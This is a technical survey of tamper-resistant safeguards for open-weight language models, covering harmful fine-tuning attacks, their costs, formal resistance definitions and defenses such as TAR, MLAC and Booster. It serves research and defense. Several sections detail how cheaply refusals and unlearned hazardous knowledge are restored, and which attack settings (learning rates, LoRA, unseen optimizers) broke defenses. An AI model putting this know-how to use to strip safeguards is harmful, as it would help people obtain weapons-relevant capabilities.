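# Tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight models

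## Open weights, safeguards and attackers

A large language model computes its answers using billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models or OpenAI's gpt-oss, is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone can download, run and change them. Developers usually build in safeguards against misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests or trying to remove dangerous knowledge from it. Tampering means changing the weights, or the model's internal activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing text), so that a safeguard stops working. Developers add tamper-resistant safeguards before release to try to make tampering fail, require a lot of resources or ruin the model.

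Mazeika (2024) argued in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a talk on a defense he helped develop, that open weights reduce the concentration of power over AI and speed up academic research, including safety research. He added that publishing a model online gives it to everyone, including terrorist groups. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months, while developers of closed models report that their systems are nearing critical levels of risk.

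### What a developer gives up

A developer that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own machines and lets users send text and receive answers through an API. The developer can filter inputs and outputs, watch for patterns of misuse, check customers' identities and close accounts. None of these controls apply to a downloaded copy. The filters are separate programs, so a person who runs the model on their own hardware can switch them off or never install them, and the developer does not see what that person asks. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore count safeguards tied to the weights among the few protections that remain.

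Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues report is downloaded over 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Even if OpenAI stopped offering the file, existing copies would keep working and circulating.

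Releasing a model's weights narrows the choice of defenses. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit for testing models against tampering, points out that a company selling fine-tuning as a service can intervene while a customer's training runs or repair the model afterwards. With open weights, the attacker controls both of those stages, so the developer can only prepare the model before release. The developer also cannot patch the copies already in circulation when someone invents a new attack.

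### How training changes a model

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how poorly the model predicts the text it should produce. Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a prompt u with a desired answer a, the loss is

L(θ) = −log p(a | u; θ)

where θ stands for all the weights and p for the probability that the model assigns to the answer. The loss is near zero when the model is almost certain to produce a, and it grows as a becomes less likely. The gradient, written ∇L, lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. In its simplest form, one training step computes the average gradient over a batch of examples and moves the weights the opposite way:

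θ(new) = θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of each weight update. Too low a rate makes training slow, and too high a rate can wreck the model.

Pretraining runs this procedure over trillions of tokens, starting from random weights, and gives the model most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning continues the procedure from the pretrained weights on a much smaller dataset. Full-parameter fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights fixed and trains two small added matrices, A and B, so a layer that computed Wx from its input x now computes Wx + BAx. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16 (the inner dimension that A and B share), A and B together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. This mostly saves memory, which lets a person with one rented graphics processor (GPU) fine-tune a very large model.

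Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, then usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide further training. Unlearning targets the model's knowledge rather than its replies. One common method pushes the model's activations on dangerous texts toward random noise while preserving its performance on other texts. Developers create both safeguards with gradient steps, and an attacker who has the weights can take more steps toward the opposite goal. This is called harmful fine-tuning, to distinguish it from benign fine-tuning, which has a legitimate purpose. If further training restores removed knowledge, researchers call it relearning.

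### Measuring harm and ability

The simplest measure of how well an attack overcomes a model's refusals is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers after the attack. The rate depends heavily on what researchers count as an answer. Some search the output for stock refusal phrases, but this method cannot distinguish useful instructions from confident nonsense. Hossain and colleagues use the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how compliant, specific and convincing each response is.

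Checking whether knowledge has been removed from a model requires a different test. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for knowledge useful in building weapons. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, and a defender hopes to bring the model's score down to about that level. However, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, and that three language models each scored 32% on that part without seeing the questions. A model can therefore score well above 25% without the relevant knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues built stricter subsets of the questions to rule out some of this guessing.

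The usual test of general ability is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, including law, history and the sciences. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor. Researchers run such a test before and after applying a defense to see how much it reduces the model's ability, and again after an attack to see how much ability remains.

### The 2023 findings

Meta had invested heavily in making Llama 2, its 2023 open-weight model, refuse harmful requests. Mazeika recalls that people removed these refusals within a week. Two research groups published measurements of the problem in October 2023.

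In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on small sets of harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat directly from its weights and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's paid service. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions that were not in the training data, had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 to 5, and measured the share that received the worst grade. They repeated the test after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used datasets of ordinary instructions.

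| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (benign) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples took five gradient steps on Llama 2 and cost less than $0.20 in fees on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test requests were new to the models, so memorized answers cannot explain the result. Qi and colleagues inferred that refusal training makes only fairly shallow changes to a model.

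The results for benign data matter most to ordinary developers, who may weaken a safeguard without noticing. Qi and colleagues suggest that new training may make a model forget some of its earlier training, or that training it to be helpful may make it less likely to refuse. Their experiments do not determine which explanation is right, but they did find that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safeguards more.

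Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) showed in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that a model ten times larger was no safer. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat with LoRA, one GPU and less than $200. The original model refused 744 of the 783 harmful requests they had assembled, and the fine-tuned model refused 5. Its MMLU score moved from 0.62 to 0.63, so the attack did not visibly reduce its general ability. They counted refusals but did not grade how useful the harmful answers were.

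### Who tampers, and what counts as success

A claim of tamper resistance means little without a description of the attacker, which security researchers call a threat model. The mildest case is a user who weakens the safeguards by accident. Qi and colleagues imagine someone who adapts a model into a tutor for high-school students and assumes, without checking, that it still refuses what it originally refused. A low-budget attacker intends harm but relies on published methods, public data and a few hours on a rented GPU. A skilled and well-funded attacker can write new training code, gather specialist data, try dozens of settings and combine fine-tuning with other ways of editing weights.

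An actor more capable than any of these could train a comparable model from scratch. Most researchers exclude this actor, because no property of a released model can hinder someone who does not need it. The cost of training from scratch therefore limits how much protection any safeguard can give.

Qi, Wei and colleagues group these cases under two standards. Average-case safety concerns the typical user, who might remove a safeguard by mistake. Worst-case security requires that no adversary within the threat model can remove it. A defense may meet the first standard but fail the second. They suggest borrowing from the way safes are rated. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could likewise specify the attacks and the attacker's budget that its safeguard withstands. Researchers have since proposed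 formal criteria based on this idea. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defense can at best make removing them sufficiently onerous.

An attack succeeds only if the model ends up harmful and still capable. A model that agrees to everything but can no longer reason is of little use to someone trying to build a weapon. Hossain and colleagues therefore count an attack only if it lowers the model's MMLU-Pro score by at most 10% of its original value. When they dropped this limit, their search found models that were rated highly harmful but had lost much of the ability that would make them dangerous. They acknowledge that the limit may not suit every kind of attack. It seems too strict for crude misuse, because a model that fails hard exam questions may still write abusive messages well enough.

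### Counting the attacker's budget

Researchers state an attacker's budget in training steps, examples, tokens, computing operations or number of attempts. Steps are the most common unit but a poor basis for comparison, since one step may process a single example or more than a hundred. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the largest settings in earlier tests included up to 3,000 steps with one example in each (Łucki and colleagues) and up to 500 steps with as many as 128 examples in each (Tamirisa and colleagues). The run with fewer steps could therefore have processed 64,000 examples, compared with 3,000 in the other.

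Operations allow a fairer comparison. Training costs roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For every token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, and computing the gradient costs about four operations more. As a worked example (arithmetic), take harmful fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens:

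6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

An accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in 36,000 seconds, or ten hours. Developers reach such speeds in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues measured 5.6 × 10¹⁴ on Nvidia's H100, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports reaching 21% of the newer B300's peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵, or about 4.7 × 10¹⁴.

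Real attacks tend to run less efficiently than the formula assumes. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their own 6.9-billion-parameter models on 305 million tokens of biology text, and each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours. The formula gives about nine GPU-hours at the assumed speed, so it provides only an order-of-magnitude estimate. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the attack would cost roughly $30 by the formula and $100 by the measured time. Casper and colleagues similarly estimate that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars, and they put the best resistance that outside testers have confirmed at several hundred steps.

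Pretraining takes far more computation than the attack in the worked example. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, applies the same formula to released models and estimates 7.2 × 10²³ operations for an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on 15 trillion tokens, and 1.7 × 10²⁴ for Qwen3-8B, trained on 36 trillion. These are about 50,000 and 120,000 times the computation used in the attack. The single accelerator that completes the attack in ten hours would need 57 years to pretrain the Llama model. A defense that made the attack a thousand times more expensive would raise its cost to about $30,000, which would deter a casual attacker but not a funded one, and would still be a fiftieth of the computing cost of pretraining the Llama model. Weaker models are cheaper to build. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining, which included several models, under a $476,000 computing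 contract, though they did not try to match the best models of that size.

A count of operations for one run does not include failed attempts. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each pairing of an attack with a model, and at ten hours a run, a search of that size would take 400 hours. The count also excludes the work of gathering data. O'Brien and colleagues could use 24,453 biology papers that specialists had already selected, but an attacker without such a collection would have to assemble one. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much this would hinder an attacker.

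## Formal definitions of a tamper-resistant model

Showing that a model resists tampering up to some budget requires a test that the model can pass or fail after every step of an attack. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) proposed such a test in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. They call a model immunized if it meets conditions of resistance, stability, generalization and, optionally, trainability.

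### The immunization criteria

The attacker in this framework fine-tunes the model to lower its harmful loss, the average loss on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Let H(t) be the harmfulness of the defended model's output after t fine-tuning steps, as scored by an automatic grader, and let C(t) be its general ability on a benchmark such as MMLU. H₀(t) and C₀(t) are the same quantities for the undefended model. The defender sets a threshold φ, the highest harmfulness it will accept.

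Strong resistance means that no number of steps is enough:

H(t) ≤ φ for every t

In terms of loss, training never brings the harmful loss down to the level at which the output becomes unacceptable. Weak resistance limits the promise to an attacker who can afford T steps:

H(t) ≤ φ for every t ≤ T

The model may fail at step T + 1, so the defender tries to push T beyond what attackers will pay for.

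Rosati and colleagues, like most researchers, exclude attackers who could train a model from scratch, so strong resistance has to mean resistance at every budget smaller than the one needed to train from scratch.

A strict defender sets φ at the harmfulness of the safety-trained model before any attack. A looser standard requires only that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended model after a successful attack. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* allows the looser standard as an early research goal on difficult datasets but does not count meeting it as an actual defense.

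Stability concerns the model at release, before the attacker has taken a step:

C(0) ≈ C₀(0)

The defense should also not make the model more biased or easier to jailbreak, which means extracting harmful answers with specially written prompts.

Generalization is necessary because the defender does not know which examples the attacker will use. If the defender prepared the model with a harmful dataset D, then H(t) must also stay at or below φ when the attacker trains on a dataset D′ that shares no examples with D. In-domain generalization covers datasets of the same kind, such as two collections of toxic text. Cross-domain generalization covers datasets of different kinds, such as toxic text for the defense and harmful questions and answers for the attack. Rosati and colleagues leave open how much cross-domain protection is realistic.

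Later evidence suggests that generalization is hard to achieve. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked four immunization methods, mainly on image generators and image classifiers. They varied the harmful data, the fine-tuning method and the starting weights one at a time. In many cases, the defended model relearned the harmful ability nearly as well as the undefended one.

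Trainability protects legitimate users who want to fine-tune the model. If B(t) is the defended model's score on a harmless task after t steps of training on that task, and B₀(t) is the undefended model's score, then

B(t₁) ≈ B₀(t₂), with |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance, so the defended model needs about as many steps to learn the task. Rosati and colleagues make this condition optional because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected. They expect, however, that people with harmless purposes would then look for ways to undo the defense.

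Researchers still judge new methods by similar criteria. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests its defense, BECON, for resistance, retained ability and trainability. It concludes that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it, so BECON's resistance is weak in the terms defined above.

### The TAR definition

The defense that Mazeika described in his talk is called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), and it trains a model against simulated attacks. The paper behind Mazeika's talk, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues published in 2025, defines success through two scores. Let S(θ) measure the safety of a model with weights θ and C(θ) its general ability. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if

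S(attack(θ)) stays high for a broad range of strong attacks

while C(θ) also remains high. For removed knowledge, S is the model's error rate on WMDP. For refusal, it is the share of harmful test requests that still fail after tampering, even when the attacker words them as jailbreaks. The condition on C is necessary because a developer could otherwise pass by overwriting the weights with noise, which would leave nothing worth stealing or using.

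The phrase "a broad range of strong attacks" doesn't specify which attacks to test. Tamirisa and colleagues used up to 26 fine-tuning attacks that differed in learning rate, optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), batch size and data, and they reported the average result for removed knowledge. An average can hide a broken safeguard, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. If 25 attacks left a model at 25% on WMDP and one restored it to 70%, the average would be just under 27%. Hossain and colleagues therefore report the most harmful result across all their attacks. They also report the average over malicious attacks, which indicates how long an attacker might have to search.

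An earlier version of the TAR paper gave 1,000 to 5,000 fine-tuning steps as an example of an attacker's budget and claimed resistance to thousands of steps. The conference version gives 500 steps as its example and claims resistance to hundreds. Both versions define "tamper-resistant" in the same words, so a developer cannot tell from the term alone which level of protection to expect.

### Attack set, budget and ability floor

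Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, express resistance as a single number. For an attack A, they define

τ(A) = the first step t at which the expected harmful loss is at or below ε

Here ε is a loss threshold, and τ is infinite if the attack never reaches it. Strong resistance means τ = ∞, and weak resistance means τ > T. The attack A must specify which weights the attacker trains, the optimizer, the rule for step sizes and any random sampling of data. For a set of attacks, τ is the smallest value over those attacks, so adding an attack can only lower the measured resistance or leave it unchanged.

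Changing the learning rate alone can make a large difference. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained a TAR-defended Llama model on biology knowledge. The model scored only 31% on the biology part of WMDP after 510 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but reached 64% after about 66 steps at 10⁻⁵. Someone who tested only the lower rate could have claimed resistance to 500 steps. A set of only fine-tuning attacks is also incomplete, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues, because a person running the model can manipulate its prompts or internal activations without training it.

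Definitions also need to set a minimum level of general ability for the released model, the attacked model, or both. A minimum for the released model prevents the defender from achieving safety by ruining the model's usefulness, while a minimum for the attacked model requires the attacker to preserve general ability too. The immunization criteria and the TAR definition set a minimum only for the released model. Hossain and colleagues set one for the attacked model by limiting its loss in MMLU-Pro score to 10%. Loosening that limit to 20% let their search find more harmful models, with especially large increases for two small Qwen models, so a resistance score depends partly on the minimum the tester chooses.

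In a hypothetical example, the developer of an 8-billion-parameter model accepts a harmfulness of at most 0.10 on the StrongREJECT scale and counts an attack only if the model keeps at least 90% of its MMLU-Pro score. The undefended version scores 41% on MMLU-Pro and the defended version scores 40%, so the defense reduces ability only slightly. A tester fine-tunes both versions on the same harmful data with the same settings, and harmfulness rises steadily in each.

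| Attacker steps | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, defended | MMLU-Pro, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 40% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 38% |

The model passes with a budget of 100 steps. The undefended version scored 0.58, which confirms that the attack was strong enough to test the model. With a budget of 1,000 steps, the same model fails because its harmfulness score is far above the threshold and its MMLU-Pro score of 38% is above the 36% floor.

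The other two terms can also change the result. If the MMLU-Pro score had fallen to 30% by step 1,000, the attack would not count and the model would pass at both budgets. If another learning rate had brought harmfulness to 0.40 by step 60, the model would fail at both.

An attack of 1,000 steps costs little more than one of 100. Suppose each step processes 4,000 tokens. By the 6 × N × D formula, and at the speed and rental price assumed earlier, 100 steps take 48 seconds and cost 4 cents, while 1,000 steps take eight minutes and cost 40 cents. Even if the real cost were several times higher, it would not stop anyone. Carlini and colleagues similarly argued in 2019, about attacks on a model's inputs, that few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000. Passing a 100-step test may still reassure a developer worried about accidental damage from a short benign run, although that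 developer would need to test benign data too.

### Two strategies and four loss templates

An attack succeeds if, at some step t, H(t) > φ while C(t) is still above the floor. A defender can try to prevent either condition. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defenses into two strategies on this basis. Anchoring tries to keep the model from becoming harmful. Self-destruction lets the harmful training proceed but tries to make general ability collapse along with it. The strategies need different tests, because a self-destructing model may give harmful-sounding answers after an attack even when the defense has worked as intended. A tester can establish whether it worked only by measuring general ability too.

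Zloczower and colleagues also sort the defenses by the loss that the defender minimizes before release. Every template for this loss contains an alignment loss, L_align, the sum of a safety loss, which measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, and an ability loss, L_ability, which measures how well it answers ordinary ones. The constants α, β and λ set the weight of the other terms.

**A robust region.** The defender looks for weights whose good behavior survives any small disturbance δ from a bounded set Δ:

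max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ L_ability(θ)

The disturbance may apply to the model's weights or activations. Training minimizes the worst loss within the region Δ, so the model should still refuse after a modest change. This assumes that the attacker's fine-tuning will not move the model outside Δ. Although the defender chooses the size of Δ, the attacker may train far enough to leave it.

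**Removal of harmful information.** Here the defender raises the harmful loss, L_harm, and strips useful structure from the activations that harmful text produces:

L_align(θ) − β L_harm(θ) + α R_purge(θ)

R_purge is a penalty that falls as that structure disappears. RepNoise, for example, pushes the activations toward random noise. If little structure remains for the attacker's gradient to use, early training steps should make little progress. The method assumes that the attacker depends on features present at release and cannot easily rebuild them or find others.

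**A simulated attack.** The defender carries out a harmful fine-tuning run during training and penalizes what comes out of it:

L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ)

In the simplest case, θ′ is the result of one harmful gradient step, but TAR simulates longer attacks. The method is anchoring if the penalty R favors a model that still refuses at θ′, and self-destruction if R favors one that has lost its ordinary abilities there. In both cases, the defender assumes that real attacks will resemble the simulated ones in length, data and settings.

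**Coupling harmful to benign loss.** The defender links the two kinds of learning without simulating an attack:

L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ)

L_couple is a term computed from harmful and benign data together. SEAM, one of the methods in this group, trains the harmful and benign gradients to point in opposite directions. A small harmful step with learning rate η changes the benign loss by approximately

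−η ∇L_harm · ∇L_benign

When the gradients oppose each other, their dot product is negative and the benign loss rises. This approximation holds only near the current weights, so the defender assumes that the gradients will stay opposed as the weights move. The defender also assumes that the attacker will do nothing to preserve the model's general ability.

Zloczower and colleagues place the fifteen methods as follows, with KT-IPA in two rows because it combines two templates.

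| Template | Anchoring | Self-destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Robust region | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote | – |
| Removal of harmful information | RepNoise, KT-IPA | – |
| Simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, KT-IPA | CTRAP |
| Coupling | – | SEAM, SDD |

The categories overlap more than the table suggests. AntiDote trains a second network to generate harmful LoRA changes and trains the model to withstand them. These changes are both disturbances to the weights and simulated attacks, and Zloczower and colleagues list the method under the robust region but discuss it under the simulated-attack template. The taxonomy also leaves out some approaches. O'Brien and colleagues removed dangerous text from the pretraining data, which doesn't require changing the loss. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues rescale a finished model's weights to slow further training while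 keeping its outputs the same.

Zloczower and colleagues argue that all four templates share a weakness: each protects only against attackers who fit a narrow set of assumptions, and nothing forces attackers to fit them after release. They base this argument on the form of the losses and do not prove that every such defense must fail. Harmfulness rose in all 72 of their attacks on defended models, but they tested only six of the fifteen methods, none of which relies on removing harmful information.

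## Defenders' own experiments: training against simulated attacks

The first evidence about a defense usually comes from the people who invented it. They choose the model, the attacks and the attacker's budget, so a good result shows only that the defense holds against the attacks they chose. They also set up the older defenses they compare with their own, and they know their own method best. When a defense is trained against simulated attacks, the same people write both the training attacks and the test attacks, which can resemble each other more than either resembles what an outsider would try.

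### Inner and outer loops

These defenses borrow from meta-learning, in which researchers train a model so that its later training goes well. A well-known method, MAML, searches for starting weights from which a few steps of fine-tuning give good results on many tasks. Defenders instead want starting weights from which fine-tuning on harmful tasks gives poor results.

Training runs in two nested loops. In the inner loop, the defender copies the current weights θ and fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would:

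θ₀ = θ, and θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L_harm(θₜ) for T steps

This produces attacked weights θ′. In the outer loop, the defender scores the attacked copy with a tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, which is high if the attack worked, and changes the original weights to lower it:

θ(new) = θ − μ∇[λ_TR L_TR(θ′) + λ_retain L_retain(θ)]

Here μ is the outer learning rate, L_retain measures performance on ordinary text, and the two λ constants balance resistance against usefulness. The defender then discards the attacked copy and starts again.

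The difficult part is the gradient of L_TR, because θ′ depends on θ through all T attack steps. By the chain rule,

∇L_TR with respect to θ = (I − ηH₀)(I − ηH₁)…(I − ηH_{T−1}) ∇L_TR(θ′)

where I is the identity matrix and Hₜ holds the second derivatives of the harmful loss at step t. Working through this product for billions of weights is very expensive. Defenders therefore usually take a first-order shortcut, which replaces the whole product with I. They compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it directly to the original ones.

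Under the shortcut, shifting the starting point shifts the end point by the same amount. In a direction where the harmful loss has constant curvature h, the end point actually shifts by (1 − ηh)^T times that amount after T attack steps. With 64 steps, this factor is 0.53 if ηh is 0.01, but only 0.04 if ηh is 0.05. In the second case, the attacker ends in nearly the same place wherever the defender starts, and the shortcut overstates the defender's influence more than twentyfold.

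### MLAC

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, applied meta-learning to this problem before chatbots made it prominent. They argued that no single strategy, whether a license, an access restriction or a technical measure, prevents harmful uses of a public model. They proposed supplementing these strategies with "task blocking", which increases the computing power, data and skill needed to adapt a model to a harmful task but does not affect its intended uses. They reported that the simpler adversarial losses common in technical defenses did little to increase those requirements.

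They developed their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), for models in the style of BERT, an early language model that researchers mostly used to classify text. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the task to be blocked as a two-way classification on data about gender bias, which is very different from keeping a chatbot from explaining how to grow a pathogen. Despite the paper's title, MLAC is an anchoring defense, unlike later self-degrading models such as CTRAP.

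MLAC sets L_TR to the attacker's loss with the sign reversed, so the defender tries to maximize the harmful loss after the simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues ran into two problems when they adapted this to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model. The prediction loss has no upper limit, and training diverged until they capped it. Even with the cap, the defender learned to raise the attacker's loss enormously for the first few inner steps, but the loss at later steps stayed low, so an attacker could overcome the defense by training for longer.

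### How TAR trains a model

TAR keeps the two loops but changes the loss and adds a preparatory stage, in which the defender installs an ordinary safeguard that does not need to resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues assigned a fixed random vector to each token and trained the model so that its activations on hazardous text pointed toward these vectors. A second loss term preserved the model's predictions on other text. For refusal, they started from the refusal training that Llama-3-8B-Instruct already had.

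The defender next samples an attacker. For biology there were six, made by combining three choices of training data with two learning rates. Each ran 64 steps of full-parameter fine-tuning with 64 examples per step. One of the data choices switches from ordinary text to biology text partway through. The team added it after two-phase attacks, which trained on both kinds of text in sequence, had broken an earlier version of the defense. With this addition, the average biology score on WMDP across all 26 test attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%, and the score after two-phase attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. A defender can evidently patch a known weakness this way, but the final test suite therefore includes attacks that the team had already adjusted its method to resist.

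After the inner steps, the defender scores the attacked copy on hazardous text that the simulated attacker did not train on. For knowledge, the score is based on entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The sum runs over the 128,256 tokens in the model's vocabulary, and pᵢ is the probability of token i. Entropy peaks at about 11.76, when every token is equally likely. L_TR is the negative of the entropy, so lowering it pushes the attacked copy toward random guessing on hazardous text. With this loss, unlike with the capped MLAC loss, the simulated attacker eventually failed at all 64 steps.

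For refusal, L_TR is a preference loss that developers normally use to teach a model which of two answers people prefer. Given a harmful request, let r be a refusal and c a compliant answer:

L_TR = −log σ(β[log(p(r)/p_ref(r)) − log(p(c)/p_ref(c))])

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β is a constant, p is the probability under the attacked copy, and p_ref is the probability under the original model. The loss falls as the attacked copy shifts toward refusing. The simulated attacker trains the copy on compliant answers, and the defender searches for starting weights from which the model still tends to refuse after that training.

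Simulating many separate attacks for every outer update would be too slow, so the team took several from a single run. The weights after 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 64 steps each count as the result of an attack of that length. If the defender scores every fourth step, one outer update takes 81 gradient computations (64 for the attack, 16 for the scores and one for the retain loss), compared with one for an ordinary training update. The first-order shortcut described above keeps the computation for the 16 scores manageable. Training took 750 outer updates for each area of knowledge and 100 for refusal.

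The retain loss has two parts:

L_retain(θ) = L_LM(θ) + ‖h(θ) − h(θ_start)‖²

The retain loss, L_retain, has two parts. The first, L_LM, is the usual prediction loss on ordinary text. The second is the squared distance between the model's current activations on that text and its activations before the simulated attacks began. For biology, the team weighted the tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, four times as heavily as L_retain.

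Removing each stage in turn showed what it contributed. With only the preparatory stage, the model scored 27.3% on biology before an attack, close to guessing, but 61.6% on average afterward. With only the simulated attacks, it scored 35.5% after an attack but 47.3% before one, so a user could have obtained much of the knowledge without tampering.

### TAR's results

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 26 attacks in biology and 24 each in chemistry and cybersecurity, usually of 500 steps. They compared it with several older methods, including LLMU (an unlearning method that uses no simulated attacks) and their adapted version of MLAC. The table gives WMDP scores, where guessing would score about 25%.

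| Subject | Undefended | LLMU after attacks | Adapted MLAC after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 50.6% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 33.6% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 35.1% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

TAR's scores after attack are the lowest of these in every subject, although the defense lowered MMLU scores by about 11 points on average. The post-attack scores are averages, and the individual biology results fall into two groups. Eighteen attacks left the model at 30% or below, including both that used a biology collection absent from TAR's training, so the defense did not depend on one dataset. The other eight attacks raised the score to between 43% and 68%. They used an optimizer absent from the simulation, a learning rate ten times lower than any in the simulation, a learning rate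 that repeatedly restarts, or LoRA. One LoRA attack reached 68%, almost the score of the undefended model.

An attacker who could try the whole list would therefore have recovered nearly all the removed biology knowledge, as the inventors' own experiment already showed. The defense worked better in the other subjects, where no attack exceeded 38% in chemistry or 36% in cybersecurity. But the undefended model had less knowledge of those subjects to recover, and the team had no equally good unseen dataset to attack with.

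A low hazardous score after an attack can also mean either that the safeguard blocked the hazardous ability specifically or that the model became less capable overall. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when TAR kept the hazardous score low, the attacked model's general ability was low as well. They consider this acceptable because preserving the model is the attacker's problem. By that account, TAR works partly by damaging the model's general ability, much as self-degrading defenses do. It could also damage the model of a legitimate user whose training data happened to contain some hazardous text.

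The most encouraging result is that TAR can resist attacks much longer than those it simulates in training. It simulated only 64 steps, yet in one plotted run the attacker's loss stayed above 7 for all 1,000 steps. Against LLMU, the same attack took fewer than 20 steps to bring the loss into the range where knowledge usually returns. In tests with simulated attacks of 8 to 64 steps, longer simulations produced longer resistance, so defenders may be able to increase resistance by using more computing power.

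Tamirisa and colleagues cut the claim in their abstract from "thousands" of steps to "hundreds", which made it less certain how much protection the training gives. Qi, Wei and colleagues had tested the earlier version and found that its resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attacker's examples, one of several failures in outside tests. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the discrepancy to their data-loading program, which had overridden their random seeds, so their test attacks had used orderings that also occurred in training. After they corrected it, five repeats of a 1,000-step attack behaved alike for about 500 steps and then diverged. They also found hazardous text in the supposedly ordinary data used for the retain loss, removed it and trained new models. The team had made its tests easier by accident, which is a good reason to value re-tests by people who use their own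 code.

TAR helped much less with refusal. The team ran five attacks using 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. Afterward, jailbreak prompts succeeded 72.5% of the time on ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 63.9% of the time on the TAR version (the text of the paper gives 61.7%). Before any attack, TAR had made the model easier to jailbreak, with a success rate of 31.4% compared with 14.7% for the ordinary model, which breaks the stability condition in the immunization criteria.

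By the end of training, the model nevertheless almost always preferred refusals throughout the simulated attacks. Most of this protection did not carry over to the real attacks, which used different conversations and ran longer, for about 170 steps at a batch size of 32.

### Booster and AntiDote

A defender can save most of TAR's cost by simulating a single step. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, add a penalty to ordinary safety training for the amount by which one harmful step lowers the harmful loss:

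L_align(θ) + λ[L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ′)]

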